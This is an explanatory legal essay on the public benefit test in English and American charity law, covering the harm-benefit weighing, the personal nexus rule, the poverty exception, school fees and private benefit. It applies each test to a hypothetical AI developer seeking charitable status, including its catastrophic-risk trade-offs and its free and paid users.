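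But a party who says that times have changed has to prove it. *Hanchett-Stamford v Attorney General & Ors* (2008), a High Court case, concerned a league that wanted to ban performing animals. Its last member had nearly £2.5 million of its assets to dispose of and asked the court to declare its work charitable. Her barrister argued that public attitudes to animals had changed since the late 1940s. Mr Justice Lewison rejected this because she had no evidence, and he did not think a judge could accept the change without it. He acknowledged that the Lords had weighed the arguments about vivisection, but he thought that weighing the pros and cons of banning performing animals would require a value judgment that courts should not make.

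Radan asks whether the scientific evidence has changed enough to justify reopening the 1947 decision. He cites an estimate that 92% of new drugs that pass preclinical testing, which routinely includes animal tests, fail in human trials. The arthritis drug Opren went through seven years of animal research before it killed 76 people in Britain. Work on a class of HIV drugs that later saved many lives stopped for four years after dogs and rats died in tests. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine found that new methods had made chimpanzees largely unnecessary in research.

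These examples weaken Lord Wright's claim of "immense and incalculable benefits", but they don't reverse the balance. A high failure rate in human trials shows that animal tests are poor predictors, but a court would want to know how much medicine would lose if all the tests stopped. Even the critics Radan quotes accept that some research might suffer. Radan thinks the outcome is hard to predict and advises campaigners against a court challenge.

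### Harm that critics must clearly demonstrate

In *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission* (2011), critics argued that private schools divide society and hold back social mobility, so the Upper Tribunal had to apply the 1947 decision. The tribunal agreed that a court must weigh benefit against harm whenever someone alleges harm and supports the allegation with evidence. It made no exception for education or religion.

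The tribunal then made it much harder to show that a purpose's harms outweigh its benefits. A purpose that would ordinarily be charitable gets "great weight", and critics must clearly demonstrate the disadvantages before a court gives them much weight. There is "a considerable burden on those seeking to change the status quo". Even when critics have demonstrated a harm, a court may be unable to weigh it if its importance depends on political values. The judges thought that a full inquiry into private education would be more like a public inquiry than a court hearing of a few days. They said that the critics' research had barely begun to examine the issue, and that Parliament should settle it.

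They said the anti-vivisection case had involved no real contest, because one side of the balance was "firmly stuck on the ground". This fairly describes the evidence in 1947, but it fits less easily with Lord Wright's view that this kind of weighing presented no difficulty. The Charity Commission's legal analysis sets out the tribunal's rule and Lord Wright's "foreseen or imagined" passage in consecutive paragraphs without reconciling them.

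In the schools judgment, the tribunal rejected the schools' argument that one school could not be blamed for the effects of a whole system. If many schools together harm society, each "cannot deny responsibility for its part in the harm", although a court would have to establish whether that school had contributed. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not dismiss the risks of a race between developers as somebody else's doing.

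### Harms that have never happened

The two approaches lead to similar answers when the harm is already visible. In 1947 the tax authorities could point to decades of medical discoveries, and the critics of private schools said the damage was already happening. Neither court had to consider an unprecedented disaster that would be very bad but was unlikely in any given year.

Critics cannot clearly demonstrate a disaster like that in advance, though they might be able to demonstrate the risk of it. Engineers can show that a dam has some chance of failing, even after it has stood for fifty years, because they have records of other dams and know how concrete ages. There would be no such records for an AI accident that killed a million people. Experts would have to estimate the risk from tests, analogies and theory, and they might disagree a great deal. A court that insisted on clear demonstration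 would then almost entirely ignore the risk, however large it was.

Lord Wright's word "imagined" seems to offer a way round this, but he was describing the consequences of a ban, which the witnesses had inferred from a long record of experiments. It would stretch his speech to say that courts must weigh every catastrophe a critic can imagine.

### Ten thousand lives and a small chance of a million deaths

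Suppose that hospitals use the example developer's model to spot infections and prescribing errors, and that good trials show it prevents 10,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that the same work could cause an accident that would kill a million people, and that experts put the chance of this at between 0.1% and 5% a year.

One way to compare the two is to multiply the number of deaths in each case by their probability. This gives the expected number of deaths, the average over a very large number of imagined years.

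| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected deaths a year | Net effect after 10,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,000 fewer deaths |
| 1% | 10,000 | no difference |
| 5% | 50,000 | 40,000 more deaths |

The expected harm equals the benefit if the probability of an accident is 1%, which is within the experts' range. A court that followed Lord Wright would have to weigh the accident even though it had never happened, and choose a probability for it. The midpoint of the range is 2.55%, which gives 25,500 expected deaths, so the purpose fails. But some forecasters combine estimates this far apart by multiplying them and taking the square root. That gives about 0.7%, or roughly 7,000 deaths, so the purpose passes. Neither method is obviously wrong and a judge would have no legal reason to prefer one, so Lord Porter's question about the scale is especially hard to answer here.

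The case would be easier for a court that followed the Upper Tribunal. It would give great weight to preventing deaths in hospital, which is an ordinary charitable purpose with good evidence behind it. It would not find the harm clearly demonstrated, because the experts' estimates differ by a factor of fifty. The purpose would therefore pass, even if the true figure were 5% and the work caused five deaths on average for every one it prevented.

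The Charity Commission does not say over what period harm must be "reasonable to expect", and the choice of period makes a large difference. At a risk of 5% a year, an accident is more likely than not within 14 years, but at 0.1% a year it would take nearly 700 years to reach that point.

Waiting for better evidence would not help much. Even if the risk of an accident were 5% a year, there would be about a 60% chance of ten years without one, so a court could learn little from a clean record. Lord Simonds's remedy, under which trustees redirect the money once a purpose proves harmful, works well for outdated doles to the poor, but it is no use if the accident itself is what proves the harm. The tribunal's demanding rule makes sense where a mistake can be put right, as it probably can for private schools, but much less sense for irreversible harm on this scale.

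The judges have left some room for a stricter approach. The tribunal also said that an organisation must establish its own charitable status, and it placed the burden on critics as people who want to change the status quo. A new AI charity would have no status quo to protect, so a court could expect its founders to deal with a credible risk without first requiring critics to prove its size. No court has yet done so in a case like this.

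### What the arithmetic leaves out

Expected deaths are a crude measure. At exactly 1%, the table shows the same expected deaths with or without the developer's work, but saving 10,000 lives every year does not simply cancel out a rare disaster that kills a million people at once. The disaster could also wreck the hospitals that were saving those lives. Many people would accept somewhat more expected deaths to avoid that risk.

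The table also does not show who bears the risk. The patients who benefit live where the company offers its service, but the accident could kill people in the 40 countries it does not serve. Nobody asked those people whether the exchange was fair.

The evidence for the first number is also stronger. The 10,000 comes from trials, while the range for the accident comes from multiplying people's opinions by a million. Both numbers also depend on what would happen without the developer. If a rival would sell hospitals an equally good tool, the developer's contribution is smaller than it looks. If rivals would cause the same accident anyway, the developer's share of the risk is smaller too, though the tribunal's remark about schools suggests that this would not excuse the developer entirely.

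A lawyer might avoid most of the arithmetic by asking whether the benefit and the risk come from the same purpose. The tribunal said a court may consider the harm done by pursuing an aim in a particular way, even if pursuing it in other ways would clearly be charitable. If a small medical model could save the 10,000 lives, and the danger came only from building much more powerful systems, the developer would have two purposes. Since the Commission judges each purpose separately, the developer would have to show that the powerful systems did some good of their own.

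### The evidence a court would receive

The best-known official assessment of these risks is the *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries. The first edition, from January 2025, reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. It found much less agreement about the next several years. Some experts thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention.

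The second edition, from February 2026, comes closer to offering evidence from the developers themselves. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Both editions mention benefits in fields such as medicine and education, but they concentrate on risk and do not try to total the good that AI does, which a judge would have to weigh against the harm. A developer would have to prove the benefit separately, with trials of particular tools, as in the hospital example.

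Under the Upper Tribunal's rule, a test that could not rule out a danger has not clearly shown that the danger exists, and a developer's lawyers would point this out. The developer's critics would answer that a company does not usually pay for safeguards against something it has no reason to expect.

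## The tobacco company trust: who counts as the public

A purpose that does more good than harm must also benefit the public or a sufficient section of it. The leading case on what counts as a sufficient section concerns the families of tobacco workers.

### The Phillips trust

In March 1930 John Phillips, a large shareholder in British American Tobacco, and his wife Elizabeth put investments in the company and some land in Trinidad into trust. After their deaths, the income was to pay for the education of children of current and former employees of the company or its subsidiary and allied companies. The fund was worth more than £125,000 after John Phillips died in 1947, and the group had over 110,000 employees.

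The trust had no end date, so it was valid only if it was charitable. Otherwise the money would go back to the couple's estates. One of the company's directors defended the trust, and the bank representing the estates opposed it. In *Oppenheim v. Tobacco Securities Trust Co Ltd* (1950, though lawyers usually date it to 1951), the House of Lords decided for the bank by four votes to one. Everyone agreed that the trust would advance education, but the majority held that the children were not a section of the public.

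Lord Simonds set two conditions. The possible beneficiaries must not be "numerically negligible", and whatever distinguishes them from everyone else must not depend on their relationship to a particular individual. The children easily met the first condition but failed the second, the rule against a personal nexus, because each qualified only through a parent's job with one group of companies.

### Where the rule came from

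The Court of Appeal had worked out the rule in *Re Compton* (1945), which concerned a gift to educate the descendants of three named families. Lord Greene compared it with a gift to the poor of a parish. A claimant from a parish fund has to show only that he is poor and lives there. A claimant under the Compton gift had to prove descent from particular people, which Lord Greene thought an essentially private qualification. He mentioned employment as another example, and a year later the same court applied his reasoning to an air-raid distress fund for the staff of one firm, Hobourn Aero Components.

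In the tobacco case, Lord Normand thought employment was private too, because each worker has a separate contract with the employer. He could not see how thousands of private contracts added up to something public.

Lord Simonds also saw a practical problem in relying on numbers. If 100,000 employees were a section of the public, he could find no reason why 1,000, 100 or 10 were not. A workforce also grows and shrinks, so a court that went by its size would have to choose a date to count it.

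The rule has some odd results. Both sides' lawyers argued on the basis that a trust for the children of tobacco workers in one named town would have been charitable, although far fewer children could have benefited. The director's barrister asked about railwaymen, who might all work for a single employer. Lord Simonds left that question until a case raised it. Lord Normand admitted that the distinction might look "over-refined and unpractical", but thought that any line between public and private trusts would produce awkward borderline cases.

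### Lord MacDermott's dissent

Lord MacDermott would have upheld the trust. He thought a judge should look at all the facts, including the size of the group and how much good the education would do. On that approach the trust was clearly public, since it covered the children of over 110,000 current employees and of former employees.

He also doubted that anyone could sort human characteristics into personal and impersonal ones. Poverty and blindness are very personal, but nobody questions a fund to educate blind children. A trust that sends boys from one particular school to university is charitable, although the boys are connected through their parents' contracts with that school. He called the Compton test "a very arbitrary and artificial rule" and said the law needed "a fresh start from a new statute". Parliament passed a new statute in 2006 but left the test in place.

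His examples are hard to answer. The best defence of the majority is probably about tax. A company that pays to educate its employees' children is giving its staff a perk, and charitable status would make other taxpayers contribute to it. Lord Greene had noticed in *Re Compton* that a family trust would escape income tax. But judges have mostly refused to rely on this argument. In 1972, two members of the House of Lords thought tax privileges were relevant and three doubted it, according to the Charity Commission's legal analysis.

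The Commission also describes an attempt to get the same perk in another way. A charitable company with the general purpose of advancing education received most of its income from one firm, and spent between 75% and 85% of its money on the children of that firm's employees. The Court of Appeal held in 1967 that the money spent on those children did not qualify for tax relief, because it benefited too narrow a group even though the company's stated purpose was wide enough. An AI company that claims to work for everyone but spends most of its money on a few customers is open to the same criticism.

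### A bridge for Methodists

The class must also suit the purpose. In *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v. Baddeley* (1955), the House of Lords considered two gifts, a mission church with a lecture room in Stratford, east of London, and a playing field in Ilford. The playing field was for residents of West Ham and Leyton who were Methodists, or likely to become Methodists, and who could not otherwise afford such facilities. The trustees wanted to pay a lower rate of stamp duty. They lost mainly because promoting "social" well-being was too vague a purpose, but Lord Simonds thought the class was also unsuitable.

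He said that a public work need not be useful to everybody. A sea wall does little for people in the Midlands, and only children benefit directly from child welfare. Here the nature of the benefit limits who can use it. But a donor may also reserve something that many people could use for a chosen few. A bridge can be a charity only if it is open to everyone, regardless of how many people cross it. The tax authorities' barrister had asked who had ever heard of a bridge "to be crossed only by impecunious Methodists".

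Lord Porter and Lord Tucker expressed no opinion on this point, so it has less authority than the rule in the tobacco case. Lord Simonds also limited it to Lord Macnaghten's fourth division, which covers purposes other than poverty, education or religion.

Lord Somervell explained why a class of beneficiaries can only be judged in relation to the trust's purpose. A very small group might be enough for a religious trust, but a recreation ground for the exclusive use of the same group might not be charitable. The difference makes sense because a chapel for Methodists still serves its purpose, while a bridge only for Methodists would exclude most of the people who need to cross the river. Similarly, the Charity Commission says that unemployed people can be a sufficient section of the public for a charity that relieves unemployment, but perhaps not for one that advances religion. A class also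 fails if the founder chose it in a "capricious" way, meaning that it has no sensible connection with the purpose.

### The exception for poverty

A charity that relieves poverty can limit its help to people who share a private link, such as a family or an employer. For more than two centuries judges had upheld gifts to a donor's "poor relations", and later to poor employees. The House of Lords confirmed this exception in *Dingle v Turner and Others* (1972), about a will that left money for a company's poor employees. A gift can be charitable if it is for a type of poor person, including poor people who work for one firm, but not if it is simply for particular poor individuals.

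Lord Cross said that whether a group is a section of the public is a matter of degree, and that "much must depend on the purpose of the trust". He would still have refused charitable status to a fund for educating the children of a company's employees, "however numerous the employees may be", because its purpose was not public. He therefore agreed with the result in the tobacco case without relying on the distinction between personal and impersonal links.

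The Charities Act 2006 cast doubt on the exception, because it required every charitable purpose to be for the public benefit. The doubt affected about 1,500 benevolent funds, including one for present and former BT staff and their dependants, which had almost two million potential beneficiaries. Another charity paid £520,000 in grants in 2010 to the poor relations of Henry Smith, who died in the seventeenth century. The attorney general asked the tribunal to settle the question, and the Upper Tribunal held in *Her Majesty's Attorney General v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2012) that a trust to relieve poverty still needed to satisfy only the benefit aspect.

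The tribunal did not decide why charities that relieve poverty may serve a narrower class of people than other charities. Mr Justice Harman had suggested in 1949 that relieving even one man's poverty might benefit the whole community, while other judges called the exception a historical anomaly that they were unwilling to extend. The tribunal applied the exception to preventing poverty only where prevention closely resembles relief. Helping someone who is about to become destitute qualifies, but a general course on managing money does not. A charity that runs such a course must serve a wider class of people.

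The people must also be poor, though they need not be destitute. In 1933 a judge accepted as charitable a gift to women with incomes between £80 and £120 a year. The Charity Commission's *Analysis of the law underpinning The Prevention or Relief of Poverty* (2008) puts that range at £14,900 to £22,400 in 2006, adjusted for average earnings.

### Members who help themselves

A large membership doesn't make a mutual benefit society a charity either. Its members pay in so that they can draw benefits, for example when they fall ill. In 1959 a court refused to treat a friendly society with 400,000 members as a charity. The Charity Commission explains that if a society's main purpose is self-help, its members are not a section of the public, however many there are.

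A charity can nonetheless restrict its services to members. Its purpose must be altruistic, enough of the public must be able to join, and membership must be a sensible way to carry out the purpose. An amateur sports charity, for example, may need to control who uses its equipment for safety reasons. Open membership alone isn't enough, because a club can admit anyone and still exist only for its members' enjoyment.

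### Good that spreads from a private class

The defenders of the Phillips trust could have said that educated children grow up to be useful to everyone. Lord Simonds answered that argument with the example of a father who sets up a trust for his son's education. The son's education may benefit other people, but that does not make the trust charitable.

The law accepts indirect benefits in some cases. Animal charities, for example, have no direct human beneficiaries but qualify through their effect on the wider community. The Upper Tribunal saw a close analogy in Harman's view of poverty. But it said the tobacco case was different, because any public benefit had to come from helping the children themselves. Judges have not given a general test for telling these situations apart. They have treated animals and poverty as special cases and have been reluctant to add others.

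### The example developer's beneficiaries

The example developer's 300 million free users are probably a section of the public. Anyone in a country the developer serves can open an account, so users qualify by living there and wanting the service. A lawyer might object that they all have a contract with the same company. In a brief remark in 2012 about charities that help water company customers, the Upper Tribunal thought that sharing a supplier was rather like belonging to the same association, a private link that only poverty charities may normally rely on. But an account with the developer is only the means of getting the service, like a library card, and nobody has to be a customer already to open one.

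It is more doubtful that the 20 million subscribers count as the public. Anyone who can pay may subscribe. Whether the price excludes the poor is a separate question, which the courts considered in the private schools case. But if the developer set up a fund to educate its subscribers' children, the fund would probably fail for the same reason as the Phillips trust, even though subscribers outnumber the tobacco group's employees by about 180 to one.

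The developer's best model, which it reserves for 500 firms, resembles the bridge for selected people. Hospitals, universities and small companies could also use the model, but the developer doesn't let them. The developer might reply that the 500 firms have hundreds of millions of customers, who get better products. Lord Simonds's example of the father and son answers this argument that benefits spread from a private class to the public.

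Staff and shareholders are not sections of the public. The staff are in the same position as the tobacco workers. Investors own 75% of the company, and their link to it is private even if some are pension funds that invest for millions of savers. The charity that owns the other 25% may spend its dividends on the public, but a court would judge that spending by the charity's own purposes.

A court would not object merely because the developer leaves out 40 countries. A charity may serve a single town, so the people of every other country are more than enough to count as the public, unless the developer had no sensible reason for choosing those 40. But the developer says that it benefits all of humanity, and its service does not benefit people in the countries it leaves out. Here the company has promised more than charity law would require.

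AI may affect people who never use it. A translator may lose work, and someone with a rare disease may get a new drug sooner. The Charity Commission counts harm to people, property or the environment, and does not say that the people harmed must also be possible beneficiaries. The translator's loss therefore counts if a critic can prove it. The patient's gain counts too if the purpose is to find new drugs and make them available. If the developer only sells a private model to a drug company, the company does not count as a section of the public just because the patient gains.

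### Benefit through economic growth

An AI developer can argue more broadly that AI will make whole economies more productive, so that people who have never used it will have higher wages and better public services.

The closest English case is *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Oldham Training and Enterprise Council* (1996). The council's objects included promoting trade and enterprise in Oldham, and it could help local businesses become more profitable in the hope of creating jobs. Mr Justice Lightman held that it was not a charity, even though its objects clause stated that the promotion of trade was for the benefit of the public. The council was free to give private benefits to businesses, and the benefits to the community were "too remote". The Court of Appeal took a similar view in the 2012 case about the landlord whose housing was not charitable. According to a barristers' summary, Maitland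 Chambers' *Helena Partnership Ltd v Revenue & Customs Commissioners & Attorney-General* (2012), stating that the purposes were for the community's benefit was not sufficient to make them charitable.

By that reasoning, a benefit to humanity that arrives only through growth would probably not count. The developer would be helping firms earn more and trusting that the gains would spread, as the Oldham council did on a smaller scale. The gains also might not reach everyone. National income could rise while translators' wages fell, and a country without access to the model might lose business to countries that have it.

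Commerce can still serve a charitable end. The Charity Commission accepted the Fairtrade Foundation, which promotes a trade mark for goods bought from poor producers on better terms, as a charity that relieves poverty. The Commission's poverty analysis explains that it first made sure there was a verifiable link between the foundation's activities and the relief of poverty. An AI charity could do the same if, for example, it gave small farmers free advice on crop disease and measured what happened to their incomes. The growth would then reach an identifiable group of poor people, and the charity would have evidence that its advice had caused it.

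### People abroad and people not yet born

An English charity may work entirely overseas. The Charity Commission accepts an overseas purpose as charitable if it would be charitable when confined to England and Wales, unless accepting it would be contrary to British public policy. The High Court approved this approach in 2002.

The courts have never settled the reason for this. People abroad may themselves be the public, or a section of it, or the public in England and Wales may benefit when charities do good overseas. The choice makes no difference for famine relief, but it could matter a great deal for an AI company whose work helps people in Britain and endangers people elsewhere. If foreigners are part of the public, a judge would have an obvious reason to weigh harm to them as heavily as harm to anyone else. If harm to them matters only through its effect on people at home, a lawyer could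 argue for giving it less weight. The Commission refers to harm to "people", which suggests that it would reject this argument, but it was not discussing this problem.

The position of future people is even less clear. Charity law has always provided for them in one sense, because most of a school's pupils will be born after its founder dies. Lord Simonds stressed that the beneficiaries need only be possible ones. The Charity Commission also considers future beneficiaries. It excludes a purpose if the number of people who can benefit, "now and in the future", is negligible, or if they are all named individuals. However, a large future class doesn't make up for a private link between its members. One couple's descendants might number a million in a few centuries, but a trust to educate them would still fail under *Re Compton*.

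These rules settle whether future people can belong to the class, but not how to weigh a benefit to them against harm to people alive now. A school does not usually have to make that trade-off, because each generation of pupils benefits in turn. AI companies sometimes do, when they defend present risks by pointing to diseases that later systems might cure. If the example developer exposed people now to a small yearly chance of disaster for the sake of people born after 2100, a court would have no precedent for weighing one group's interests against the other's.

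## The private schools case: fees and private gain

A service that anyone may buy can be too expensive for most people. In 2011 the Upper Tribunal had to decide whether schools charging about £12,000 a year were serving the public. The same judgment contains the rule that critics must clearly demonstrate harm, but most of it is about fees.

### The guidance under challenge

The Charities Act 2006 required the Charity Commission to publish guidance on public benefit. It published general guidance in January 2008 and a supplement on fees that December. Under the guidance, a charity could not "unreasonably" restrict the opportunity to benefit by people's ability to pay, and it could not exclude people in poverty from that opportunity. The Commission then assessed some charities, including five schools. According to the Charity Commission's *Update on public benefit guidance* (2012), a briefing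 for MPs, two of the five failed to show more than token provision for the poor. The Commission required both to write improvement plans, and later accepted the results.

The Independent Schools Council, which represented about 1,270 schools, some 980 of them charities, asked for a judicial review of the guidance. The attorney general separately sent the tribunal a list of questions about an imaginary school.

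The council said the Commission was taking over decisions that belonged to trustees. It argued that trustees had to consider what to do for people who could not afford the fees, but did not have to ensure that any poor children benefited. It said its schools charged £12,558 a year on average and gave £255.5 million in means-tested reductions to 36,750 children. That is about £6,950 per child, a little over half the average fee. It put the schools' tax advantages at £88 million a year, and said the state would have to spend far more to teach the same children.

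The Commission argued that people who couldn't pay had to benefit in some material way. The Education Review Group, made up of people involved in education who opposed the schools' position, went further, saying that many schools provided "gold-plated" facilities, far beyond any charitable need for education, at a price most families could not pay. The judges did not try to settle the dispute over the figures, because each school has to answer for its own conduct.

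### What the tribunal decided

The tribunal held that a school would not be a charity if its constitution allowed it to teach only children whose families could pay the full cost. No earlier case had decided this, but a judge in 1767 had described charity as a gift that "extends to the poor as well as to the rich", and others had said similar things since. The tribunal doubted that any such school existed.

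Private schools are formally open to anyone, but their fees keep most people out. Such a school normally remains a charity, because its status depends on its purposes. However, its trustees break their duty if they run it in a way that excludes the poor, except temporarily. The council therefore lost its main argument.

As in the poverty cases, a person can be poor without being destitute. The tribunal broadly described a poor person as one who cannot reasonably afford the full cost of the service, but it also referred to people who are not poor and still cannot pay. Whether a child is poor depends on the family's means. If another charity pays the fees, the child is still poor, but the tribunal would generally treat fees paid by a parent's employer as a private benefit.

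A school must provide more than a minimal benefit to the poor. The judges ruled out a token benefit offered only to "cock a snook at the Charity Commission". Trustees who pass that threshold must still ask what a trustee acting in the interests of the whole community would do with the school's resources. Several answers may be proper, and a court can intervene only if the trustees provide less than any reasonable trustee would. The judges deliberately avoided asking whether the provision itself was reasonable, since the Commission or a court would then be imposing its own opinion. Their main criticism of the guidance was that it used that test.

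They also questioned why a few scholarships should let a school that mostly teaches the rich keep its charitable status. They imagined a grant-making fund that gave 10% of its income to the poor and spent the other 90% on repaying wealthy families' school fees. The fund would be misusing its money, because it could just as easily have helped other people. A school without a large endowment has less choice, since it needs fees to pay its teachers. It may therefore favour pupils who can pay, as long as it does enough for those who cannot.

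The benefit must also be educational. Bursaries matter most, but lending teachers, laboratories or a swimming pool to a state school counts too. Opening the pool to the neighbours does not count, because the school's purpose is education. Teaching materials on a website count for little, because they cost little to provide and their effect is uncertain. The saving to the state also failed to impress the judges, who called it speculative.

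The attorney general's imaginary school took about 70 pupils a year and charged each of them £12,000. The judges gave tentative answers about what would be enough:

| What the school does | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Offers nothing to anyone except pupils who pay in full | Not enough, unless temporary |
| Gives a full scholarship to 1 new pupil in 70 | Not enough |
| Gives full scholarships to 7 in 70 | Probably enough |
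| Gives full scholarships to 35 in 70 | Enough |
| Shares lessons and similar help with state pupils | A start, but unlikely to be enough |
| Spends £200,000 a year, about 3% of its fee income, on a state academy | Probably enough by itself |

### The private hospital in Sydney

The rule about token provision comes largely from *Re Resch* (1969), a case about a gift to St Vincent's Private Hospital in Sydney. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held in a judgment by Lord Wilberforce that the hospital was charitable although it charged most patients.

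The private hospital had 82 beds and stood beside a public one with more than 500, run by the same nuns. In 1963 it charged between £31 10s and £44 9s a week. Insurance made these fees easier to afford. For 11 to 14 shillings a week, a man could cover himself, his wife and his young children, and the insurer would pay between £21 and £33 12s towards each week in hospital, for up to 12 weeks a year. The highest payment covered the cheapest bed. The hospital also treated some patients free or at a reduced price.

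Wilberforce said that expensive treatment could be charitable even if only people "of some means" could use it, so long as it met a public need and was not provided for profit. A nursing home that admitted only the rich would not be charitable. He also counted the private hospital's benefits to people who never used it, because it relieved pressure on the public hospital and helped raise the standard of care there.

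The council's barrister pointed out that Wilberforce had never said how much the poor must benefit. The tribunal replied that he could not have thought their access was negligible, and concluded that token provision would not be enough. The tribunal gave less weight to indirect benefits than Wilberforce had, because he had evidence of how one hospital helped a neighbouring hospital, while nobody had shown that state schools would struggle to absorb the pupils if particular private schools closed.

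### What the Commission withdrew

In November 2011 the Upper Tribunal heard arguments about what to do with the faulty guidance. The Commission wanted to leave it in place with a declaration explaining the errors, partly because it feared that a quashing order would produce ill-informed headlines. The tribunal gave that fear little weight. It refused to leave the guidance in place because trustees had to state in their annual reports whether they had taken account of it, and some of it was now known to be wrong. But it allowed the Commission to withdraw the faulty passages itself.

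The Commission removed the supplement on fees, two sections of the general guidance, and the words about ability to pay. Civil Society's *Charity Commission amends its public benefit guidance* (2011) reported the change on 21 December. The Commission did not appeal.

In 2013 three shorter guides, on the public benefit requirement, running a charity, and reporting, replaced the old guidance. Local Government Lawyer's *Charity Commission publishes revised public benefit guidance for charities* quoted the Commission's summary of the rule on fees: trustees decide how to provide for the poor but "must act reasonably and make more than a minimal provision". The tribunal had avoided the word "reasonable", but the Commission's summary is close enough to the tribunal's position if it means only that trustees must stay within the range of decisions open to them. The Commission also published examples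 of suitable benefits but did not say how much of any of them would be enough.

### A rule without a number

Both sides could claim a win, since the council had overturned the guidance on fees and the Commission had established that charities must make actual provision for the poor. But the judges admitted that they had not given anyone the clarity they wanted, and Solicitors Journal headlined its report *Disappointment as tribunal fails to clarify charity law* (2011). The trustees of a school that gives three free places in 70 still cannot tell whether they are breaking the law. In *Clearer public benefit guidance*, Dibble, writing as a lawyer for the Commission, added that it was unclear exactly who counted as poor and whether someone who could pay nothing had to receive a full subsidy.

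The judges said that a fair figure depends on too many things, including a school's accounts, salaries, class sizes and endowment. They wondered whether a school in Hackney, a poorer part of London, should face the same test as one in prosperous Guildford. The council's lawyer, Matthew Burgess, told Out-Law, a law firm's news service, that the Commission's old approach had reduced public benefit to "a crude calculation".

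This is a good argument against a single quota, since a 10% rule would be easy for a school with a large endowment to meet but might ruin a school without one. It is weaker against a rough minimum, which the judges came close to setting when they rejected one place in 70 as too few. Without a minimum, it is hard for an outsider to challenge a school, because they have to show that no reasonable trustee would do so little, and most of the evidence is in the school's own files.

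### Gain as a by-product

Charging fees is different from making money for owners. In 1951 a judge accepted a fee-charging girls' school as charitable because it was not run for profit, and he distinguished it from commercial schools. In a later case about homes for elderly people, another judge thought it crucial that the providers were not acting for their own profit.

A charity may still make particular people better off, provided that the gain is only a by-product of its purpose. The Charity Commission's *Examples of personal benefit* (2013) explains that both the nature and the amount of the gain matter, and that it can go to an organisation as well as a person. The Commission's *Analysis of the law relating to public benefit* (2013) gives some generous examples. Judges have allowed a hospital charity to provide a rest home for its nurses, because rested nurses make a hospital more efficient,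 and a trust for orthopaedic hospitals to pay for an annual dinner for the aldermen who ran it.

The 1971 case of the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting is closer to the business of an AI company. The council sold reports of court decisions, mainly to lawyers, who used them to earn their living. The Court of Appeal held that it was a charity, because accurate reports help everyone who depends on the law and the council could not distribute profits to its members. The Glasgow police athletic association failed to qualify as a charity in 1953 because its members' own recreation was one of its purposes, even though sport may have made them better police officers. In *Private benefit*, the Scottish charity regulator, OSCR, says that the private benefit must be "not an end in itself".

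### American Campaign Academy

American tax law bars charities from passing their earnings to insiders. Its private benefit doctrine also covers gains to outsiders who have no control over the charity. The leading case on this doctrine is *American Campaign Academy v Commissioner*, which the United States Tax Court decided in 1989.

The academy trained people to work on election campaigns. It grew out of a training programme run by the committee that helps Republicans win seats in the House of Representatives, and a Republican trust funded the academy. One of its topics was "Why are people Republicans?", and no graduate was known to have worked for a Democrat.

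The tax authority accepted that the academy taught its students something useful, but refused to exempt it from tax, and the court upheld the refusal. The students were a proper group to benefit, but the court thought that supplying trained staff to Republican candidates and committees was also a substantial part of the academy's purpose. The academy argued that a party with millions of supporters could not be a private interest. The court replied that size alone does not make a group a charitable class, much as the House of Lords had said about 110,000 tobacco employees.

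The tax authority had accepted other schools that trained workers for a whole industry, even though employers gained from them. The court distinguished these schools because the gain spread across the industry instead of going to one chosen side. If a non-profit laboratory published an AI model that any company could use, many companies would profit and the laboratory might still qualify. It would find it harder to qualify if it built the model for three selected companies.

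An English court would more likely have refused the academy because of its politics. English judges have used similar reasoning only occasionally, as when they denied tax relief on money an educational charity had spent on the families of one firm's employees. The American doctrine applies more widely because its test also covers conduct.

### The free model

Suppose the example developer had no investors and ran the same service as a charity. Its $20 monthly subscription would cost $240 a year, which is little compared with school fees but a lot for a farm worker in a poor country. Its trustees would therefore have to make more than minimal provision for people who could not pay.

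By number of users, the developer does far better than any private school. About 94% of its 320 million individual users pay nothing, whereas the tribunal thought free places for 10% of new pupils would probably be enough. But the developer's free users get a weaker model, while pupils with scholarships sit in the same classroom as everyone else. Free users are a little like state school pupils who come to a private school for a few lessons, which the tribunal doubted would be enough.

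The answer depends on how much weaker the free model is at what the charity exists to do. If the charity's purpose is education, and trials show that the free model teaches algebra almost as well as the paid one, free users are getting the main service and the provision is well above the minimum. If the free model stops after five questions a day, it looks more like the old exam papers that the imaginary school put online, to which the tribunal gave no significant weight. A charity set up to give the public access to the most capable AI would be in a worse position, since even its paying subscribers do not get that.

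Spending is another way to measure this. The imaginary school probably did enough by spending about 3% of its fee income on a state academy. The same share of the developer's $5.8 billion would be $174 million a year, or 58 cents for each free user. This is only a rough guide, because the tribunal refused to turn its example into a formula, but a developer that spent much less would need to explain why.

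Advertising the paid model would not by itself disqualify the free one. The tribunal ignored the neighbours' use of the pool because public swimming did not advance the school's educational purpose, but a free algebra lesson is still education even if the developer hopes the pupil will subscribe.

The restricted model is harder to defend. Trustees could say they need the $1 billion from the 500 firms to pay for the free service, just as schools need fees. But they would also have to explain why they turn away a university that offers the same price.

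### The investors' 75%

Investors own three-quarters of the real developer. If it paid out a $1 billion profit, they would receive $750 million.

The best argument for treating this private gain as incidental is that building a large AI model takes a great deal of money, and the people who supply it expect a return. OpenAI's defenders say much the same about its investors. Charities also pay for capital. For example, a hospital charity can borrow from a bank to build a ward, and the interest is a cost of treating patients.

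However, a bank that lends money for a ward receives an agreed sum, and once it has been repaid, the charity keeps the ward and everything the ward earns. The developer's shareholders own part of the business itself, so their gain grows without limit as it succeeds. The size of their gain also counts against them, because they receive three dollars for every one that goes to the charity. The developer might need investors for its work, but their profit is one of the reasons the company exists, so it isn't a by-product. Capping their returns at a fixed amount would make their position more like the bank's, though a court would still ask whether the cap was higher than the charity needed to offer.

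A charity may make a surplus. The schools council reported that its members' operating surpluses were steady at 6.5% to 7.5%, and the Sydney hospital sometimes had substantial surpluses on a cash basis. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Charity Handbook* explains that a charity cannot normally pay profits to its members or trustees, and has to put them back into its charitable work. If a company can pay dividends to private shareholders, one of its purposes is to enrich them, so it cannot be a charity however much good it also does. This would be true even if it gave away 90% of its profits, as long as the shareholders had a right to the rest.

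### Why a charity may own a company

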